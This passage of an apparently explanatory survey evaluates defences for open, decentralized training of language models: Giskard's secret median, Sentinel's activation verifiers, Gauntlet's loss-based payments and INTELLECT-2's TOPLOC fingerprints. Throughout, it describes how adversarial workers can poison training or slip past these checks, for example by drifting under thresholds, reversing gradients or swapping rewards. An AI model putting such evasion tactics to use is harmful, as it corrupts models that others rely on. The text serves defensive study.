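Secure aggregation also stops a server from using robust rules such as the median. Some systems reveal a little information about the updates so that the server can use such rules. Touat and colleagues describe SHARE, which secretly sums updates within random groups and then applies a robust rule to the groups' averages. Like Chen, Su and Xu's median of group averages, this works only if there are few adversaries. Another system, BREA, hides the updates but reveals to the server the distances between them, which is enough to run Krum.

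Touat and colleagues' own protocol, Giskard, computes a median without a server and without revealing any update. It finds the median of each parameter by asking all participants a series of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is your value at most p?" and publishing only the number who answer yes. If more than half do, the median is at most p, and otherwise it is higher. In case A, with a search that starts between −2 and 2, six questions are enough to come close:

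| Value of p | Participants who answer yes | Remaining range for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 4 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | 6 | 0.875 to 0.9375 |

The middle of the last range is 0.906, and the true median is 0.9.

To keep the answers secret, each participant splits its answer into shares and gives one to each member of a small committee. A few members cannot reconstruct the answer from their shares, but each member can add up the shares it holds to get a share of the total. The committee also checks that each answer is 0 or 1, without learning which, so nobody can vote more than once. The committees form a tree, and each passes its total to the one above. The top committee adds random noise, so that the published count reveals little about any single participant, and announces the next value of p.

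The median can withstand any share of adversaries below half, but Giskard requires that they make up less than a quarter of participants. Above that, some committees could contain enough adversaries to falsify totals or reconstruct secret answers. The three adversaries in case A are therefore too many for the protocol. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to control before the protocol starts, and that messages between honest participants arrive on time.

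Giskard spreads the work much more evenly than a single-committee design. With a million participants and 1% adversaries, the busiest participant sends and receives 722 times less data. The amounts are still enormous. Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest participant sends and receives 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 with 10% adversaries, and about 2 terabytes in a network of a million. They say these figures cover ten questions about one parameter.

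The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 1.3 million parameters, like the photograph classifier mentioned earlier, the busiest participant would need to handle roughly 500 petabytes per round even in the smaller network. The figures for large networks are estimated from the protocol's components, not measured in a run with a million machines. They show that the design scales well with the number of participants, but not that anyone could use it to train a neural network today.

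The accuracy tests ran without encryption, with 100 participants, 25 of them adversaries who could see the honest updates. On handwritten digits, when participants' data differed moderately, Giskard's median kept at least 96% accuracy under two attacks. On small colour photographs, with equally varied data, it reached 21% under inner product manipulation and 31% under A Little Is Enough. A more elaborate rule called CAF, which repeatedly reduces the weight of updates that vary in suspicious directions, reached 59% and 67% under the same two attacks. Touat and colleagues could not use CAF in Giskard because it requires too much computation on secret values.

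## Verification in open training of language models

Open runs that train language models mostly use public text, so they need not hide individual updates as Giskard does. The operator can inspect everything a worker sends, although strangers own the machines. Three recent systems do this in different ways:

| System | What it checks | Who checks | Who must be honest | Adversaries assumed | Evidence |
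|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Numbers that one part of the model passes to the next | Verifier machines between the parts | The verifiers, the workers with the first and last layers, and everyone in the first phase | Fewer than half of the workers for each part | Planted adversaries, 25% or 37.5% for each part |
| Gauntlet | Whether an update lowers the loss | Validators who put up a deposit | The validator with the largest deposit | No stated limit | Simulated faulty worker, two live runs |
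| INTELLECT-2 | Whether the right model wrote a text | Validator machines | The validators, the relay servers and the training cluster | No stated limit | Tests with swapped models, one live run |

None of them repeats a worker's whole training step, as an audit would.

### Attacks on a model split by layers

In pipeline parallelism, each stage is a group of consecutive layers. A worker receives activations, which are the numbers the previous stage computed from the text. It runs its stage's layers on them and passes the results to the next stage. The last stage computes the loss, and gradients then travel back through the stages. Several workers usually hold copies of the same stage and process different batches.

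A false activation affects every later stage. Honest workers who receive it compute correctly on bad input, so their results look wrong too, and a defence may wrongly flag them as malicious.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much damage one dishonest stage can do. They fine-tuned language models split across six machines and let one stage reverse the sign of its activations. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a collection of scientific abstracts, a 70% attack rate raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 35 to 843. At a 30% rate, perplexity was 29, better than without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked model had overfitted, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of weak attacks.

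### Sentinel's running average

*SENTINEL*, from the company Pluralis Research, puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Every message passes through one of them. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations,

m_new = β · m + (1 − β) · (average of what the stage's workers just sent),

and a similar average for the gradients. In the main experiments β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients.

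The average is a useful reference only if it starts out correct, so training begins with a warm-up of 1,000 steps in which all workers are honest. The operator of a model with 40 stages might run the warm-up on 40 of its own machines and then admit 280 outside workers.

After the warm-up, the verifier compares each message with the running average in four ways: the average difference, the squared distance after rescaling, the share of values with the opposite sign, and the difference in how the values are distributed. Each measure has its own threshold, which depends on recent normal deviations. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are their quartiles, the verifier flags a message whose deviation Γ satisfies

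|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁).

The usual value of k is 1.5. With quartiles of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the verifier would flag any value of 0.4 or less, or 1.6 or more. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

A flagged message does not enter the running average. The verifier warns later verifiers that the batch is tainted, so they do not blame honest workers. During the backward pass, workers receive the stored average gradient instead of one computed from false activations, and the adversary notices nothing unusual.

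Each flag adds one to the worker's violation counter, and five violations lead to a ban. The counter falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row, which protects honest workers who occasionally send something odd. A deviation 100 times above the threshold leads to an immediate ban.

### Why each stage needs an honest majority

Adversaries who stay just inside the threshold can slowly pull the running average towards themselves. Suppose honest workers send 1.0, the verifier accepts anything within 0.1 of the average, and every adversary sends a value exactly 0.1 below it. If a is the share of adversaries at the stage, the average moves towards

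1 − 0.1 · a/(1 − a).

With three adversaries among ten workers, as in case A, it settles at 0.96. With six, as in case B, it moves toward 0.85. After 27 steps it has fallen below 0.9, and the verifier starts flagging the honest workers because they are more than 0.1 away from it. This happens only if a, the adversaries' share of the workers, is above one half. In practice thresholds change and activations vary, but the example shows why even a correct start does not protect a stage with an adversarial majority.

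An honest majority overall does not guarantee one at every stage. If there are eight workers per stage and each has a 25% chance of being an adversary, at least half of a given stage are adversaries with a probability of 11%. Across 16 stages, the chance that this happens at least once is about 86%. *SENTINEL* proves that random assignment keeps this risk below ε if the overall share of adversaries is at most

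½ − √(ln(s/ε)/(2d)),

where s is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. For 16 stages, a 25% share and a 1% risk, the formula requires 60 workers per stage. The main experiments had only eight, but they placed a fixed number of adversaries at each attacked stage, always below half. They therefore did not test what happens when chance gives adversaries a majority at one stage.

### How well Sentinel finds adversaries

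In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of banned workers who were adversaries) and recall (the share of adversaries the verifiers banned) and reaches 100% only if both do.

| Attack | Adversaries per stage | F1 | Average steps to a ban | Loss with Sentinel | Loss without an attack |
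|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 25% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Reversed gradients | 25% | 0% | no bans | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with hidden noise | 25% | 88% | 230 | 3.95 | 3.82 |
| Mixed attacks | 37.5% | 88% | 78 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Mixed activation attacks, model with 4 billion parameters | 37.5% | 80% | not given | 3.71 | 3.67 |

Sentinel is very effective against crude attacks on activations. Without it, adversaries who sent zeros raised the loss to 11.76. The paper claims F1 scores consistently above 90% in its introduction and above 85% in its conclusion, but the test with the largest model, which 176 workers trained, had a score of 80%. Almost a third of the adversaries in that test were not banned, which lowered the score.

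A method can also score high while banning honest workers. In the mixed test in the table, the published percentages are consistent with bans on 36 of 39 adversaries and seven honest workers. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and delayed activations, recall was 100% but precision was only 37.5%. That precision equals the share of adversaries, so banning every worker would have given the same result.

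*SENTINEL* argues that the attacks it misses do little harm, and proves that their effect on training is proportional to the threshold. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the participants in each stage are adversaries and that the threshold is fixed. In the tests, randomly flipping the signs of 1% of gradient values escaped detection entirely and raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, no better than without Sentinel. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability, which is far milder than a collapse but hardly negligible for an operator.

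Adversaries who attack together are harder to find. In most of the main tests, only a quarter of the adversaries were active at the same time. Detection worked well until more than about 60% of them attacked together. Above that level, Sentinel raised many more false alarms.

One test used adversaries who knew the method and kept their own running average to imitate normal messages. Sentinel caught all of them when they made up 25% of participants. But without a defence, this attack raised the loss to almost 7.8, so it was not subtle. An attacker who wants a backdoor can use a much smaller change, and *SENTINEL* leaves backdoors to other defences.

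A more realistic trial used 128 rented cloud machines that could drop out at any time. Up to 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage were adversaries, and training continued normally with Sentinel but broke down without it. The researchers planted these adversaries, so this was also a controlled attack.

### Random checks and duplicated layers

*SENTINEL* rejects random checks because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps. This is a fair objection to audits that let unchecked messages through, since at an audit rate of 10%, an adversary has a 59% chance of sending five false messages before it is caught.

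However, Sentinel doesn't always ban adversaries faster than auditing does. Its bans took 6.5 steps on average when adversaries sent zeros and 53 to 78 steps in the mixed tests, while auditing at a rate of 10% takes ten false messages on average to catch a participant that always cheats. Sentinel's advantage is that it checks every message immediately and can limit the damage before the ban.

Recomputation would catch the reversed gradients that Sentinel missed as soon as an auditor checked one. An operator could therefore screen all messages with Sentinel and recompute a random few. The verifier already sees a worker's input and output, so an auditor would need only the parameters of that worker's stage and hardware that rounds the same way, not a machine large enough for the whole model. A sudden collapse is also easier to repair than a small, unnoticed bias, because the operator can restore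 a saved model.

Lu and colleagues instead duplicate every calculation. Each stage holds a copy of the previous stage's layers and repeats that stage's work before doing its own. A trusted server relays the messages, so each stage gets the same input the previous one received. If stage 5 raises an alarm, either stage 4 sent a false result or the alarm is false, so the server skips both stages for that step and continues with the rest.

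Lu and colleagues argue that this detects every attack, but they did not measure the detection rate separately. Their argument covers one dishonest stage and assumes that the server, the first stage and the last stage are honest. If stages 4 and 5 collude, stage 5 can stay silent, and nobody else repeats stage 4's calculation. Having a possible accomplice repeat the calculation is therefore a weaker check than having a trusted auditor do it.

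*SENTINEL* reports a speed of 12,966 tokens per second for its own method and 6,483 for duplication, with F1 scores of 89.5% and 100%, respectively. The figures for duplication appear to be calculated rather than measured, because the first speed is exactly twice the second and the paper calls the comparison conceptual. Running every layer twice should roughly halve the speed, but the comparison leaves out random audits, which would require far less computation.

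The verifiers are cheap because they do not run the model. *SENTINEL* prices one at $0.154 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker that trains part of a 4-billion-parameter model. At those prices, the 32 verifiers in the cloud trial would add about 3% to the cost of its 128 workers.

### Paying workers for lower loss

Open runs often pay their workers, which attracts people who want the money without doing the work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays for useful updates. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose users earn digital tokens for computing. Gauntlet's first live run trained Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, with no restrictions on who could join or what hardware they used.

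Gauntlet tests an update much as Zeno does: a validator applies a small step of the update and measures how much the loss falls on random training text. The result varies a lot from round to round, and in the Templar-1B run the validators could compare only five workers per round, so they ranked these five and used the ranking to adjust each worker's long-term rating, as in chess.

To find workers who copy someone else's update, the validator assigns each worker its own text. It then measures how much the worker's update improves the model on this text and on other text. The worker gets +1 if the model improved more on the assigned text and −1 if it improved less, and the validator keeps a running average μ of these results. An honest worker's average should be positive, while the average of a worker that ignored its assigned text should end up near zero. The worker's score is μ times its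 rating.

The validator also runs quick checks on many more workers in each round. It looks for late or badly formatted updates and compares a few of each worker's parameters with its own to see whether the worker's model is out of date. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so a worker that fails five times in a row keeps less than a quarter of its score.

Payment grows with the square of a worker's margin over the lowest score. A worker 10 points above the lowest score earns 100 units, while ten workers each 1 point above it earn 10 units in total. This discourages people from splitting one powerful computer among many identities to earn more, but it would not deter a saboteur.

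Only the 15 highest-scoring workers contribute to the shared model, and each gets the same weight after rescaling, so a single adversary can supply at most 6.7% of the average. If the scores identify adversaries correctly, honest workers can fill all 15 places even when they are a minority of participants. But the published rule fills every place no matter how low the scores are, so with only ten honest workers, five adversaries would supply a third of the average.

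Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that one bad update can do harm before the worker's score falls. With 25 workers and five comparisons per round, Gauntlet fully tests each worker once every five rounds on average. A backdoor that doesn't change the model's behaviour on ordinary text could pass every test.

Gauntlet also lets workers use extra data or change their training settings, because it pays for improvements to the model rather than for a prescribed calculation. This encourages better updates, but an auditor cannot recompute an update without knowing those choices, which rules out the strictest check.

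The system requires trust in validators instead of workers. Several validators deposit tokens, called a stake, and the blockchain combines their scores to set the payments. In the 2025 version, only the validator with the largest stake published the list of 15 workers and the saved models for newcomers, so anyone able to buy the largest stake could decide whose updates counted.

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an outside analysis, also raises doubts about how closely payments on the wider network follow performance. It describes the original rewards as based on stake and tests a formula that adds a performance score. In one setting, the new formula increased the correlation between workers' performance and their pay by only about 0.03. The analysis covers Bittensor's general reward system, so it does not show whether Gauntlet's scores are accurate.

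### Two live runs with Gauntlet

The controlled tests of Gauntlet's ratings compared three simulated workers. One trained normally, one used twice as much data, and one fell three steps behind. The ratings ranked them correctly, but none of the workers was trying to harm the model.

The Templar-1B run lasted 20,000 rounds and produced a model about as good as one trained by ordinary means for the same number of steps. On a test of everyday reasoning, both got 51% of the questions right. Lidin and colleagues say that rescaling updates greatly reduced the effect of faulty workers, but they give no figures for this. They did not control how much data the workers used, so the comparison with ordinary training is weak evidence about efficiency.

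Covenant-72B used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. Lidin and colleagues report at least 70 different participants over the run, which processed about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20.

Gauntlet thus left out an average of 7.5 updates per round, but most of these were not necessarily bad. The limit of 20 excluded at least 4.4 of them, so at most 3.1 failed to qualify for other reasons, which could include copying, poor quality or technical faults. These figures do not measure how many adversaries took part, if any did.

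The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. On a test of everyday reasoning, the finished model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. These results are good evidence that strangers can train a large model together under normal conditions, with money at stake. The report describes no deliberate attack, so the results don't show whether Gauntlet would stop a determined one.

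Gauntlet also assigns the text in this run, so a trusted auditor could add a stricter check by repeating some of the workers' training. Workers trained for 20 minutes per round, so auditing a tenth of the roughly 17 updates per round would take two machines like theirs. The auditor would also need each worker's optimizer state and error-feedback buffer, which stores the parts of earlier updates that compression left out. Workers would have to publish hashes of both in every round.

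At two bytes per parameter, the buffer alone takes up 144 gigabytes. Uploading it for the audit would take almost three hours at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assume, so the audit would finish at least eight rounds late. It could still lead to a ban, but the false update would already be in the model.

### Checking who wrote the training text

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect improved a 32-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each mathematics or programming problem, and training makes the better answers more likely. Strangers' computers ran the model to generate the answers, while a trusted cluster computed the gradients. An adversary could therefore submit false training text but not a false gradient.

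This division suits reinforcement learning because generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the training, so the operator could leave most of the work to untrusted machines and still control every update.

To check that the current model had processed an answer, the validators used TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*. While writing, the worker records a short fingerprint of the model's internal activations after every 32 tokens:

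1. It takes the activations from the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest values.
2. It treats each position and value as a point and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic.
3. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one extra number needed to decode them, 258 bytes in all.

The validator runs the finished text through the same model, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial. Checking the text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator processes all the tokens at once while the worker had to produce them one by one.

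TOPLOC tolerates small rounding differences between GPUs, which affect large values less than small ones. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, up to 38 of the 128 values may differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. The average and median differences in the remaining digits must also stay below set limits.

Ong and colleagues report that in their tests on models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A worker might make such changes to save money. An adversary who wants to influence training would look for a smaller change that stays within TOPLOC's limits, and these results do not rule out that one exists.

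Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier system would take about 23 days to produce a cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

A valid fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A worker could generate the answer with a smaller model and then run the large model over it once. The validators therefore also check whether the large model would have been likely to choose those tokens. They reject an answer that ends early unless the model gave the end marker a probability above 10%. A fixed seed determines which problems each worker gets, so workers cannot pick easy ones.

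These checks do not stop a worker from generating ten answers and submitting only the one it prefers. The seed fixes the problems but not the random choices the model makes while writing, and the chosen answer would still come from the right model and look normal.

A worker could also lie about whether an answer was correct. Workers tested the model's programs on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues say only that validators checked whether the reported rewards fell within set bounds. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a worker could swap the two while staying within the bounds, which would train the model to give wrong answers. A trusted machine could prevent this by repeating the tests on a random sample of answers.

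The validators judge each submission separately, so these checks do not need most workers to be honest. In case B, if the validators checked everything and caught every false submission, the four honest workers could still supply the run with answers, although they would need longer to write enough. In practice, the validators checked only a random sample to save time, so false answers outside the sample could still reach the training cluster. A worker that failed a check lost its place and part or all of its deposit.

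The experiments took two weeks in total. The finished model solved 78.8% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6% for the model it started from, but was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues describe normal operation rather than a planted attack, and they do not report how many submissions were rejected. The result shows that checking did not prevent useful training. Verification usually took less than a minute, and making the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%.
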